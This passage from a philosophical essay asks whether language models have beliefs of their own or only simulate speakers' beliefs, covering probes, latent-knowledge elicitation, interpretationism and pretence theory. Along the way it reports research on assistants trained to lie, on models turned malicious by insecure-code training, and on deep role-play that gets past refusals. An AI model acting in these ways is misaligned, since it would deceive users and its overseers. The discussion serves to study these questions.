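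Shanahan and colleagues add that the simulator doesn't settle on one character. Suppose a chatbot plays twenty questions and has to "think of" an object. At the end it names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. A person who had thought of a teapot at the start would say "teapot" both times. They conclude that the chatbot never chose an object, and that it similarly keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows the range as the conversation goes on. The analogy applies less well to Anna's cup, because the story gives the colour the brother used, so a competent model should answer "red" every time.

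Shanahan and colleagues also consider honest mistakes, such as when a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup tells a user that France are the champions. In a person this would be a false belief, but they say the chatbot doesn't literally believe it. On their account, it is playing a helpful and knowledgeable character, and a knowledgeable person in 2018 would have believed it.

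They also explain how to tell such a mistake from an invention or a lie without examining the network's internals. When the user regenerates the reply, the answers vary a lot if the model is making something up, but stay much the same if the character is honestly mistaken. A lying character may be just as consistent, but its lies depend on what the listener knows. A dishonest car dealer will lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. A user can detect this by playing each buyer in a separate conversation.

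All this concerns base models. Shanahan and colleagues warn that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may begin to break down after further training of the kind every commercial chatbot has had. Discussing trained assistants, Marks and colleagues write that "it may be fraught to anthropomorphize an LLM", for example by attributing beliefs to it, but that it is "sensible to anthropomorphize characters in an LLM-generated story", including the Assistant.

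Their account of training says how the Assistant gets its beliefs. In pretraining the network learns a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each example in post-training pairs an input x with a reply y, and works as evidence about who would reply like that. For a hypothesis h about the Assistant, Bayes' rule gives

P(h | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, h) · P(h)

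where ∝ means "is proportional to". A hypothesis gains probability if the reply was likely on that hypothesis, and loses it otherwise.

This helps to explain a strange result that Marks and colleagues report from work by Betley and colleagues. A model trained on answers with archaic names for birds went on to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states. An example with invented numbers shows how a few training examples could have this effect. If the odds that the Assistant is from the 19th century start at 1 to 999, and such anIstant would use the old name a hundred times as often as a modern one, one example raises the odds to 100 to 999. A second raises them to 10,000 to 999, a probability of 0.91. Marks and colleagues think that equating training with this kind of updating is somewhat too strong. But the training never mentioned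 states, and it is hard to see why the model's answer about them would change unless it depended on who was speaking.

In the comments on the post, one reader objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well. Marks and colleagues say that training on insecure code makes a model malicious in general because malicious people write such code. If the model had stayed benign, the reader wrote, they could have said that most insecure code comes from well-meaning beginners. One author replied that the code in the experiment looks deliberately harmful, and that the theory could not have explained the opposite result in the bird experiment, because old bird names are obviously associated with the 19th century. The reply is convincing about the birds, but the reader's request for predictions made in advance is still fair.

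### The argument in steps

The case for the view can be set out like this:

1. To predict the next word well, a network has to infer what kind of author produced the text so far.
2. Authors differ in what they believe, and what they write depends on it.
3. So the state that drives the next word encodes the author's belief.
4. No other state of the network does the work of a belief.
5. So every belief in the network belongs to a speaker whom it simulates.

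The first two premises need a small qualification. Hardly anyone disagrees about the capital of France, so a network can complete a sentence about it with little information about the author. Where authors do disagree, the encyclopedia and TruthfulQA give good reason to accept the third step.

The fourth premise is the contested one. Steps 1 to 3 imply only that the author's belief is one of the things that drive the next word. A network might infer what Anna believes from what happened in the kitchen and what she could see. The state that drives the word "blue" would then encode her belief, but the network would have derived it from an earlier state that encodes what happened.

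Andreas denies that the network as a whole has beliefs because its training data come from people with incompatible beliefs. But contradictory sources don't prevent a reader from having beliefs. A historian who reads contradictory chronicles may form a firm view of what happened, and that view may help the historian guess what the next chronicler will claim. A defender of Andreas's position can answer that the historian's beliefs also matter outside the archive, while a base model only continues texts. This supports the fourth premise better than the contradictions do, though it applies less clearly to an assistant that books flights and edits files.

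### One store of facts for many speakers

The main objection to the view is based on the space a network saves by storing the facts only once. Speakers agree on far more than they disagree on. Even a fantasy novel changes only a few of the rules, and its characters still get wet in the rain. Suppose a network simulates 1,000 speakers, each with a belief on 10,000 matters, and each speaker departs from the facts on 100 of them. Keeping a full list for every speaker takes 10 million entries. Keeping the facts once, with a list of departures for each speaker, takes 10,000 + 1,000 × 100 = 110,000. A network of limited size, trained to predict as much as it can, should end up with something like the second arrangement.

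A single store would also make new situations easier to handle. If the wind knocks Anna's cup off the table and breaks it while the house is empty, nobody in the story believes the cup is broken. The network still has to represent that it is broken to predict what Anna will find when she comes home. If such a store exists, it contains what the network treats as true before adjusting for anyone's errors, which seems a lot like a belief of its own.

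The reply is that stored facts are information, which need not be anyone's belief. A video game keeps a record of which doors are locked and uses it to work out what every character does, but we don't think the game believes the doors are locked. Holders of the view describe networks in much this way. Andreas denies that the encyclopedia network is an agent, but says in the same passage that it "encodes a great deal of information" about how the propositions relate. Shanahan and colleagues attribute the honest mistake about the World Cup to a truthful character and incorrect information in the weights.

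The reply does show that usefulness for prediction isn't enough to make a store of information a belief, since the game's record of its doors is as useful as could be without being one. But that record can't be wrong, because any door it lists as locked is locked in the game. A network's information that France are champions is about something outside the network, and it is wrong. An old map is a closer comparison, because it can also be wrong without believing anything. But a map does nothing until somebody reads it, whereas the network's store, if it has one, takes in new evidence from the text and affects the next word without any reader. The more it does this, the closer it comes to the standards that Herrmann and Levinstein set for a belief-like state, and the more the defender needs to explain what is still missing.

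Marks and colleagues run into the same difficulty when they discuss mistakes. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know any better. They attribute an assistant's miscounting of the letters in "strawberry" to something like the second case, and write that "the underlying LLM itself does not know the number of R's". This treats the network itself as ignorant, so it would be odd to deny that it can know things. They could consistently reply that "know" is only short for "have the information", but then much of the dispute about the store is about which word to use for it.

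Part of the disagreement over this view is about wording, and the rest is about how the network is built. If the network keeps separate beliefs for each speaker, editing the Assistant's belief about the capital of France should not affect the belief of an equally well-informed simulated travel writer. If all speakers draw on one store of beliefs, editing that store should change the belief for every speaker except those who already differed from it on that point.

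### The phrase "the model's latent knowledge"

AI safety researchers often speak of eliciting a model's *latent knowledge*, meaning what the model knows but may not report. In forum discussions of this research, defenders of the simulator view have objected that the phrase presupposes a single agent with a single, well-defined body of knowledge. They argue that a base model contains a broad range of simulated speakers and no such agent, so it has no secret knowledge to find. Post-training narrows the range, but not necessarily to one speaker. It might leave a cluster of honest assistants and a cluster of their opposites, which an unusual prompt could bring out. Finding out what the model knows would then require asking about each cluster.

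The objection is fair against much loose talk about what models believe. Even if it is right, a base model may still contain something like a pooled verdict on each question, which the network computes from all its evidence before adapting it to the speaker at hand. The middle layers would be a natural place to look for this verdict, and later layers for the adaptation. Such a verdict is hard to distinguish from the shared store, and a researcher could look for it without assuming that the network is an agent.

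Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raise a related worry in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, though they are willing to speak of an agent's own knowledge. In a post about the paper, they write that they expect powerful models to represent the knowledge of simulated agents in much the same way as their own. Those agents need not be human or ignorant. A model might simulate a near copy of its own agent that is wrong only on the point a researcher wants to check, because imagining what would follow if one were wrong is a useful way to reason. A probe could easily pick up the copy's belief instead of the model's. Farquhar and colleagues consider it moderately plausible that models mark their own knowledge distinctively, but they add that this is even less likely if everything in a model is a simulated character.

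### What should happen when the persona changes

On the simulator view, a reading of the belief behind the model's words should follow the speaker. It should follow what the speaker believes, though, and not what the speaker says. Suppose the model has read the story of the cup and then speaks in turn as the Assistant, as Anna, and as a dealer who knows the cup is red but tells customers it is blue. The two views lead to these readings for "The cup is blue":

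| Persona | What the persona says | Reading if beliefs belong to speakers | Reading if the network has one belief of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Assistant | false | false | false |
| Anna, sincerely mistaken | true | true | false |
| The dealer, lying | true | false | false |

The views differ only in Anna's row. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses historical figures such as Darwin as personas who are sincerely mistaken.

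The difference between Anna and the dealer also matters for detecting lies. Marks and colleagues imagine developers who train an assistant to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play a persona who knows about the Games and lies. It could also learn to switch, when the Games come up, to a persona whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know about them. The user would see the same denial either way. A lie detector that compares what a speaker says with what that speaker believes would flag the first assistant but not the second, even though the network has the results of the Games in both cases.

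If the probe consistently read "false" while the model played Anna, that would count against the view but wouldn't refute it. A defender could say that the probe had found the shared store, or the belief of the story's narrator, who knows about the paint. To rule out the narrator, researchers need a text in which no speaker knows the claim is false. For example, a base model could continue a medical treatise from 1800 that recommends bleeding for fever, a treatment that both the author and the intended readers believe in. If the probe still read "Bleeding cures fever" as false, the reading wouldn't match the belief of anyone in the text. The defender might attribute it to a simulated modern editor, but the view is untestable if a speaker can be added to explain any reading, so the speakers have to be listed before the probe is run.

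To rule out that the state is only a store of information, researchers need evidence that it guides the model by default, as a standard of ownership would require. It would also help to show that the network encodes this state differently from any speaker's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues list such a demonstration among the results that would make them more hopeful about finding a model's knowledge without labelled examples.

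An experiment has already found a result that a pure simulator should not produce, though for preferences rather than beliefs. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic, an unfinished message from a user who is about to flip a coin. The user will ask for a harmless probability problem if it lands heads and for help with poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though the Assistant doesn't control how the user's coin lands. Over many versions of the message, the base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances. Marks and colleagues consider two explanations and don't claim to know which is right. Post-training may have given the network preferences that go beyond the Assistant, or the Assistant's traits may carry over to the other speakers the network simulates.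 The same design would work for beliefs. Researchers could train the Assistant to hold a harmless false belief, then test whether simulated characters with no reason to share that belief also express it.

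## The view that no internal state is the network's own belief

Philosophers hold this view for two largely unrelated reasons. Some deny that a network trained on text has beliefs at all, because its internal states serve to get the text right rather than to represent the world accurately, as beliefs do. Others accept that a chatbot believes things, but take a belief to be a pattern in its behaviour, not a state inside it. Suppose a probe decodes "The cup is red" from the network's activations. The first group would say that the probe has found only useful information, and the second that it has found at most part of the machinery that produces the pattern of behaviour.

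### States that answer to text

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, make a case that no internal state of a language model is the model's own belief. Whoever knows something also believes it, so a model that knows that Paris is the capital of France would believe it too. But a model could carry this information without knowing it, as snow carries information about animals when it shows their tracks.

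They then grant, for the sake of argument, that a network's states represent the world, which other critics dispute. But a representation need not be a belief. Someone can imagine being the head chef of a French restaurant without making a mistake, even though what they imagine is false. Believing it would be a mistake, even if the belief made them more confident in the kitchen. Truth is therefore the *standard of correctness* for belief, meaning that a false belief is defective simply because it is false.

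For a base model, Hofweber and colleagues derive the standard from the model's purpose, which is to match the probabilities of tokens in its training text. A state that contributes to the right probabilities meets that standard whether or not it represents the world truly. Even in a network that builds a detailed model of the world, a false picture would not be a flaw if it was simpler and helped the network learn the text. Suppose most people who write about goldfish repeat the myth that the fish forget everything within seconds. A state that marks the myth as true helps a base model continue "A goldfish's memory lasts", so it needs no correction by the standard of prediction.

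The argument may not apply to most of the chatbots that people use, because their developers had people rate the model's replies and then adjusted the weights towards replies that earned high ratings. If the raters reward truthfulness, Hofweber and colleagues argue, being true can become part of the function of the network's states, which makes those states beliefs. They make the same exception for a model that receives images from a camera and responds to what is in front of it, and for a model whose developers selected the training text for its truth. Text that merely happens to be true would not be enough, because a function depends on what a thing is for. Hofweber and colleagues say only that models trained on ratings "might well have beliefs", and they acknowledge that raters reward what they think is true. A rater who thinks Anna's cup is green will reward "green", and the state behind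 the answer may then count as correct when it matches the rater's opinion.

Beliefs that aim at truth should also be coherent. Suppose a model gives "It will rain" a probability of 0.9 and "It will not rain" a probability of 0.4. One way to score this pair is to add the squared differences between each probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Probabilities for rain and no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it does not |
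|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.17 | 1.17 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.125 |

The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for every incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth however things turn out. Anyone who aims at truth therefore has a reason to be coherent. A base model doesn't aim at truth, and its training text contradicts itself. As Hofweber and colleagues point out, this makes it hard to tell whether a chatbot that contradicts itself has failed as a believer or succeeded in reproducing its training text.

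On Hofweber and colleagues' account, further training could turn a truth direction into a belief without changing the direction, its accuracy or its effect on the output. The direction would meet Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards equally well before and after the training. This is awkward for probing because, if the account is right, researchers cannot tell whether a state is a belief by measuring activations alone. They must also know what the training selected for.

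### Tracking the truth in order to predict

Shanahan (2022) makes an earlier, blunter argument for this view in *Talking About Large Language Models*. He compares a bare model to an encyclopedia, which contains knowledge without knowing anything. If someone says that Wikipedia knew where Burundi is, we take it as a figure of speech. He argues that a bare model only models which words are likely to follow others, so its mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth.

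Levinstein and Herrmann quote this argument in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and reject its last step because, as they also argue in their later paper, tracking the truth can be a means of predicting text. Similarly, an investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about which companies will do well.

Levinstein and Herrmann don't conclude that networks have beliefs, because tracking the truth is not always useful. Researchers have modelled situations in which evolution favours creatures that misperceive what they stand to gain from an encounter. In other models, a creature that learns about its surroundings before it acts does no better than one with a fixed response, so having beliefs gives it no advantage. Text prediction could resemble either situation in some areas, which is why Levinstein and Herrmann call the question "largely an empirical matter". They propose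 to identify the hidden variables that a network uses to predict text, and to ask whether these make up a model of the world and can be true or false. They also suggest testing degrees of belief with games of chance. If a prompt describes an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, the degree of belief read from the network for "The ball drawn is purple" should be about 0.4.

Hofweber and colleagues, who wrote later, can accept all this. They agree that a true picture of the world may help a network predict, but object that its truth would still be only a means to prediction. But the investor's beliefs are means to profit, and they are still defective when they are false. Evolution shaped human beliefs for reproduction, so if serving another end disqualified a state, people would have no beliefs either. The natural reply is that evolution favoured our ways of forming beliefs *because*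 the results were often true, which made truth part of their function. Pretraining can do the same. If a state survived training because it was true, we have as much reason to hold it to the standard of truth as we have for our own beliefs. That reason is missing if the state survived because people repeat a myth about goldfish. So the argument from standards of correctness does not show that base models in general lack beliefs, though it may show that particular states are not beliefs.

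### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

The other argument for the view starts from how we attribute beliefs to anyone. According to *interpretationism*, or interpretivism, a system has a belief if attributing it helps to predict what the system does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version, in which a system has a belief to the degree that we can predict what it does by treating it as an agent who holds that belief. Donald Davidson, who also developed the idea, stressed that an interpreter has to assume the other party is mostly consistent and mostly right, since otherwise no behaviour would favour one interpretation over another.

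An interpreter assigns beliefs and desires together. If Anna's brother takes an umbrella, he may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want some shade. If he also brings in the washing, he more likely expects rain. Each further act rules out some combinations, and the interpreter keeps the simplest set of beliefs and desires that makes sense of most of what he does. The interpreter treats an occasional act that doesn't fit as a slip.

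This procedure does not require one internal state for each belief. Anna has presumably never thought about whether her cup is smaller than the Pacific Ocean, but we say she believes it is because she would answer and act accordingly. A language model would also give the right answer, but its network need not contain a state for this fact before the question arrives, and it might use different parts to answer a different question about the same fact. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* explains that, on Dennett's approach, an explicit representation is perhaps enough for a belief but is not necessary. A probe's failure to find such a representation is therefore weak evidence against a belief.

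Hofweber and colleagues offer a simple measure of belief from outputs. To find how strongly a model believes a statement p, ask it whether p is the case and compare the probabilities of its possible replies:

strength of belief in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

If "yes" and its equivalents have a total probability of 0.6, "no" and its equivalents 0.2, and evasive replies the rest, the strength is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The formula assumes sincerity, and Hofweber and colleagues say that it won't work for models that can lie. Looking at more than one reply helps an interpreter detect insincerity. If a dealer tells every customer that a car is safe but won't let his children ride in it, his behaviour as a whole shows that he doesn't believe it's safe.

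One can use the interpretivist's method without accepting interpretivism. In his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers credits the systems we talk to with "quasi-beliefs". Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers defines a quasi-belief as interpretivists define a belief, but doesn't offer this as an account of what belief is. He therefore avoids a common objection to interpretivism, which DeVita presses in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, that it attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely. How freely it does so depends on how accurate the predictions have to be, and until recently nobody had a systematic way of measuring their accuracy for language models.

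### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder proposed such a measure in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* in September 2026. They reasoned that if a model acts on a belief about some unknown fact, a single number for the strength of that belief should predict the model's answers to many different questions.

They took 500 cases from each of three areas. In the medical cases, the unknown was whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. In the cases from Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to work out who among them is a werewolf, it was whether a certain player is one. In the social science cases, it was which of two conditions in an experiment produced the higher average result.

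For each case, every model answered sixteen questions. Three were about how likely the event was, and the model answered one with a number, one on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one by choosing among five ranges of probability. The other thirteen required a decision. One was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve presented each of four levels of risk in three ways, as a probability threshold, a bet, and a comparison of how bad two errors would be. The table also shows what an invented belief of 12% that the patient is ill would imply.

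| Act if the probability is at least | Bet: points won if ill, lost if not | Cost of missing a case, relative to a false alarm | Decision at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19, 1 | 19 times | act |
| 10% | 9, 1 | 9 times | act |
| 20% | 4, 1 | 4 times | do not act |
| 33.3% | 2, 1 | 2 times | do not act |

It is hard to attribute any single belief to a model that screens a patient at a 20% threshold but declines a bet that pays 19 points.

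Smolin and Wilder treated the strength of belief, z, as a hidden quantity between 0 and 1 and related it to each yes-or-no decision by

logit P(act | z) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)) and β > 0

The condition on β means that a stronger belief can only make the act more likely. Without this kind of restriction, a single number could encode any behaviour. They fitted α and β for each question on one part of the cases. On new cases, they estimated z from the three reports of likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and predicted the reports. Their main score, the concordance index, is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5.

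For highly capable models, the score was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. These predictions stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two areas and tested it on the third, or left out one way of presenting the risk. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement.

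Less capable models were less predictable, and their decisions depended more on wording. Many needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold, an effect that largely disappeared in the strongest model. Smolin and Wilder still think such models can have degrees of belief, but that the models don't translate them consistently into probabilities. They conclude that "early LLMs" are not necessarily well described as having beliefs, while highly capable ones are. The contrast is one of capability rather than age, since they ranked their nine models by a capability index, and one of the weak ones, Gemma 3 4B, is newer than Llama 3.1 70B. Their method needs only outputs, so they could include two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, whose activations outside researchers cannot examine.

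Smolin and Wilder claim only that belief is useful for prediction. They studied only single decisions about yes-or-no unknowns, and they say that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that it is evidence of belief. They also leave open whether a belief needs a particular kind of internal state, and warn against assuming that models form beliefs as people do. A sceptic might add that a kidney-risk calculator connected to thirteen decision rules would be perfectly coherent. The interpretationist can reply that the calculator could not play Werewolf, and that belief is a useful description because the formula succeeds across areas. But then a believer differs from a calculator only in breadth, which will not satisfy people who think that belief requires something more.

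### One network, two believers

Even if a pattern of beliefs is coherent, the question remains whose beliefs they are. Smolin and Wilder began to address this question by having two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times before stating a probability. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities within a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict answers that followed another, though generally less well. The beliefs thus belong partly to the model and partly to the particular run. Smolin and Wilder did not test personas, which make the question harder to answer.

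A network might speak as a modern doctor under one instruction and as a physician of 1800 under another. Each character answers the sixteen questions about whether bleeding will cure a patient's fever, and each set of answers is fully coherent. The doctor's answers fit a belief that bleeding has a 2% chance of working, and the physician's fit a belief that it has a 90% chance. An interpreter who fits a single belief to all the answers will get something near 50%, which predicts neither set. Two beliefs predict both sets very well, but then someone must hold each belief.

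If the beliefs are not the network's own, the obvious candidates for having them are its personas. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) defend a version of this view in *Where is the Mind?* for stable characters that recur across contexts, rather than for any role a model can briefly play. They draw on work by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models play 275 roles and recorded their activations. Four dimensions captured 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and nineteen in Llama 3.3 70B. If a few numbers largely determine which character is speaking, attributing beliefs to characters is a manageable way to predict what a model will do.

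This view has a problem when the character changes during a conversation. Users can gradually lead an assistant into a persona that claims to be conscious, which Chalmers calls "Aura". If each persona is a separate believer, Aura begins with access to everything the network has stored from the Assistant's turns, as if born with somebody else's memories. Beckmann and Butlin accept that this counts against the view.

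In a small experiment with Qwen 3 32B, they found that the speaking persona depends on what the network has stored. They took a conversation in which the model had taken on the Aura persona and changed the activations stored for the model's own earlier words, and only those, by about 15% along one direction. When asked who it was, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times, while the altered model called itself a "language model" every time.

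Such connections are a reason to treat the whole conversation as the believer, as Chalmers does. The change from the Assistant to Aura is then a change of character in one individual, like that of Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. This view works less well if a user asks the doctor and the physician to debate in one conversation, because one believer would hold both views at once.

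Another answer is that the belief belongs to the default assistant, which is only playing the physician, as an actor would. Some behaviour supports this. Beckmann and Butlin report that an assistant playing Voldemort refuses harmful requests, while a model drawn more deeply into the character does not. The assistant's values therefore explain the limits of the role-play, at least while the role is shallow. But a base model has no default assistant, and further training can change a chatbot's default persona. Training on 6,000 examples of insecure code made one model malicious on unrelated subjects. If the default persona's beliefs are the network's own, narrow training can replace both the beliefs and the persona that holds them.

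Perhaps no one believes anything about bleeding. Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate partly because its behaviour varies too much between contexts for any coherent description, and one could add that its characters are fictions. This view avoids inventing owners for beliefs, but it discards descriptions that predict each character's answers well. It also ignores what the characters agree on, such as the location of Paris. Crediting the network with only the beliefs that all its personas share would leave little, because a prompt can produce a persona who denies almost anything. An interpreter could instead credit the network with beliefs about speakers, for example that a physician of 1800 would recommend bleeding. These beliefs are coherent, but they do not settle whether the network believes bleeding works.

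By their own standard, interpretationists should attribute a belief to the persona when the character is stable, because that attribution predicts the most with the fewest assumptions. The pattern is then real and the belief may be too, but neither belongs to the network. Philosophers who also require an internal state behind each belief can check whether such states change with the persona. Beckmann and Butlin say that their persona views will gain support if researchers find belief-like states that do, and lose it if these states turn out to be insensitive to who is speaking.

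## How theories of pretence and belief attribution separate own from others' beliefs

Someone who reads Anna's story has two colours in mind for one cup but believes only one of them. Adults do this easily. Psychologists who study how children pretend, and how people keep track of each other's beliefs, have developed theories of how a mind can hold a content without believing it. These theories are about people, but they distinguish believed contents from others by how a system handles them, so researchers can look for the same difference in a network.

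### Information that holds only in some places

Cosmides and Tooby (2000), in *Consider the Source*, start with naive realism, the condition of a mind that acts on and draws inferences from whatever information it contains. Such a mind has no label for "true", because it keeps nothing that it would need to label false. New information replaces any old information it makes obsolete. In their words, "true equals accessible". A naive realist couldn't follow Anna's story. It would have "the cup is blue" until the painting and "the cup is red" afterwards. Because it would no longer have any record of Anna's belief, it would expect her to look for a red cup. Cosmides and Tooby suspect that all animal minds started out like this and that the human mind still works this way by default.

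People need something more because much of what they know holds only in some places or at some times. !Kung San hunters tip their arrows with a poison from one local species of beetle, which is toxic only as a larva. To use the poison, a hunter has to know how long it lasts on the arrow and whether it works on lions as well as gazelles. Applying such information outside its limits does harm, and inferences drawn from it spread the harm to other beliefs.

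Cosmides and Tooby call this the scope problem. They propose a system of tags and procedures that controls where information can be used. Source tags record whether an item came from oneself or someone else, or from sight or memory. Scope tags record the conditions under which the item holds. An item is *architecturally true* if it can be used anywhere in the system and combined with any other item there. An architecturally true item can be false, because the term describes how the system treats the item.

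### The banana and the telephone

Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, found a version of this problem in the games of two-year-olds. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone still knows that it is a banana, and this distinguishes pretence from error. If I jump up because I mistakenly think there is a spider on the table, I act as if there were one, but I'm not pretending. The pretending child has two representations of the same object at once, and Leslie asks why the false one doesn't interfere with the true one.

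He illustrates the danger with a child who pretends that a shell is a cup. If the child linked the idea of a cup to the shell in the same way as to real cups, "cup" would gradually come to mean shells too. Eventually the child couldn't pretend that a shell was a cup, because to that child it would be one. Other people's pretence poses a similar danger. Infants learn what telephones are partly by seeing people talk into them. A child who learned in the same way from seeing their mother talk into a banana would form mistaken ideas about bananas or about her.

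Leslie's solution is *decoupling*. When the child looks at the banana, perception supplies a primary representation, "this is a banana", which describes the world and has the usual effects on what the child does. A mechanism then copies it and puts the copy in what amounts to quotation marks. The copy loses its usual effects, while the original keeps them, so the child can still decide to eat the banana. Inside the quotation marks, the mechanism can safely turn the copy into "this banana is a telephone" and add what the child knows about telephones. Finally, it connects the result to an agent and to the object in front of the child:

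PRETEND (agent, "it is a telephone", this banana)

The agent can be the child or mother, so the same structure serves for playing and for understanding someone else's play.

The child can also reason within the game. In Leslie's pretend tea party, child and experimenter "fill" two empty cups, and the experimenter turns one of them upside down. Asked for the empty cup, two-year-olds point to the one that was turned upside down, though both have been empty throughout. They apply what they know about real liquids to the pretend tea. Leslie's rule is that an inference from a decoupled premise has a decoupled conclusion. If the cup "contains tea" and the child tips it over, the table becomes "wet" only within the game.

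Leslie extends this account to belief because "believe" works much like "pretend". "John believes the cat is white" leaves open whether the cat is white, just as pretending that a cup is full leaves open whether it is. A reader of Anna's story would therefore have a plain representation, "the cup is red", and a second one of the form BELIEVE (Anna, "it is blue", this cup). Yet children usually begin to understand false beliefs about two years after they start to pretend. Leslie explains the delay by noting that people who pretend make the content obvious, sometimes by announcing "This is a telephone!", while a child would have to infer Anna's belief from what she did and didn't see.

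### A box for what would be so

In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich replace Leslie's quotation marks with boxes. They say that a person's beliefs are in a *belief box*, meaning that beliefs have similar causes and effects, not that they share a place in the brain. They add a *possible-world box*, which holds descriptions of what the world would be like if some assumption were true. Both boxes use the same code, and the same inference mechanism works on both. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone puts "this is a telephone" in the possible-world box but not in the belief box, so the child doesn't end up believing it.

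Nichols and Stich point out that marks and boxes are two notations for one idea, since giving marked contents different effects from unmarked ones amounts to giving them their own box. Their account adds a way for background knowledge to enter the pretence. Someone pretending that a banana is a telephone needs to use what they know about telephones but leave out the belief that the object is a banana. Nichols and Stich suggest that all of the pretender's beliefs go into the possible-world box except those that conflict with the premise. On their account, the mechanism that filters out the conflicts is the same one that revises beliefs after surprising news. Stich's example is hearing from his doctor that President Kennedy had been killed, which changed many of his beliefs at once. Nichols and Stich admit that nobody knows how this mechanism works, but they hold that people must have one.

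They also think people use the possible-world box to understand other minds. For this purpose a filter that removes only contradictions would not be enough, as Anna's case shows:

| What a reader of the story believes | Does it contradict "the cup is blue"? | Does Anna believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| The cup is on the kitchen table | no | yes |
| Wet paint comes off on fingers | no | yes |
| The cup is red | yes | no |
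| There is a brush with red paint in the sink | no | no |

The filter would remove "The cup is red" but keep the brush in the sink, since a blue cup and a red brush can exist in the same kitchen. A reader who relied on it would credit Anna with knowing about the brush. To leave the brush out of Anna's beliefs, the reader has to consider what she could have seen, and Leslie thinks this step makes false belief hard for children.

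### Whether pretence needs a concept of pretending

Leslie and his critics disagree about what the child has to understand. In his theory, even solitary pretence requires the concept PRETEND, so the child represents someone as being in a certain state of mind. Leslie calls this *metarepresentation*, the representation of a representation. According to Nichols and Stich, the psychologist Josef Perner and other critics objected to the word because they thought metarepresentation requires thinking of a representation *as* a representation, and two-year-olds may have no concept of representation at all. A reader can keep "blue" in a separate file under Anna's name without representing her belief as a belief, which requires grasping that it is about the cup and can be wrong about it. Leslie replied that he had meant "metarepresentation" as a technical term, and Leslie (1994) uses "M-representation"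 instead. This answers the objection to the word, but Leslie kept the claim that pretence requires the concept PRETEND.

Nichols and Stich reject the claim that a child needs a concept of pretending in order to pretend. A thirsty animal wants water without having a concept of wanting, and they see no more reason why pretending would require a concept of pretending. Leslie had pointed out that pretence and the words for mental states have the same odd logic, because one can pretend or believe that there is a monster when there isn't one. But wanting and believing themselves also have this logic, since a child can want to meet Santa Claus even though he doesn't exist. If the odd logic showed that pretenders need the concept PRETEND, it would also show that nobody can want anything without the concept of wanting.

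A better argument for Leslie's theory is that children start to pretend and start to join in other people's pretence at about the same age. Friedman and Leslie (2007) restate the theory's claim that both abilities depend on one concept, PRETEND. Nichols and Stich answer that a child can join in without thinking about her mother's mind, just by noticing that her mother is behaving in a way that would make sense if the banana were a telephone. Leslie (2000) argues that a child who represented only her mother's behaviour would miss its significance. This is convincing if "behaviour" means movements of the arm and mouth. But a child who notices when the behaviour would make sense has understood quite a lot, probably enough to join in by taking the banana and saying hello to Daddy.

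The remaining evidence concerns autism. In a study Leslie describes, children watched one person hide an object and leave, and then another person move it. Of the autistic children, 80% wrongly said that the first person would look where the object now was, while about 85% of typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome correctly said that the person would look where they had hidden it. All the children passed control questions about where the object had been and where it was now. Autistic children also pretend less than other children of the same mental age, which suggests that pretending and understanding beliefs share a mechanism. Nichols and Stich accept this, but think the shared mechanism could be the one that keeps contents separate, which would explain both difficulties without the concept PRETEND.

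Their view seems more plausible, at least for solitary pretence. So a system can keep Anna's "blue" separate from its own beliefs without any concept of belief. To show that it represents her belief as a belief, we would also need evidence that it connects the content to what Anna saw and what she will do.

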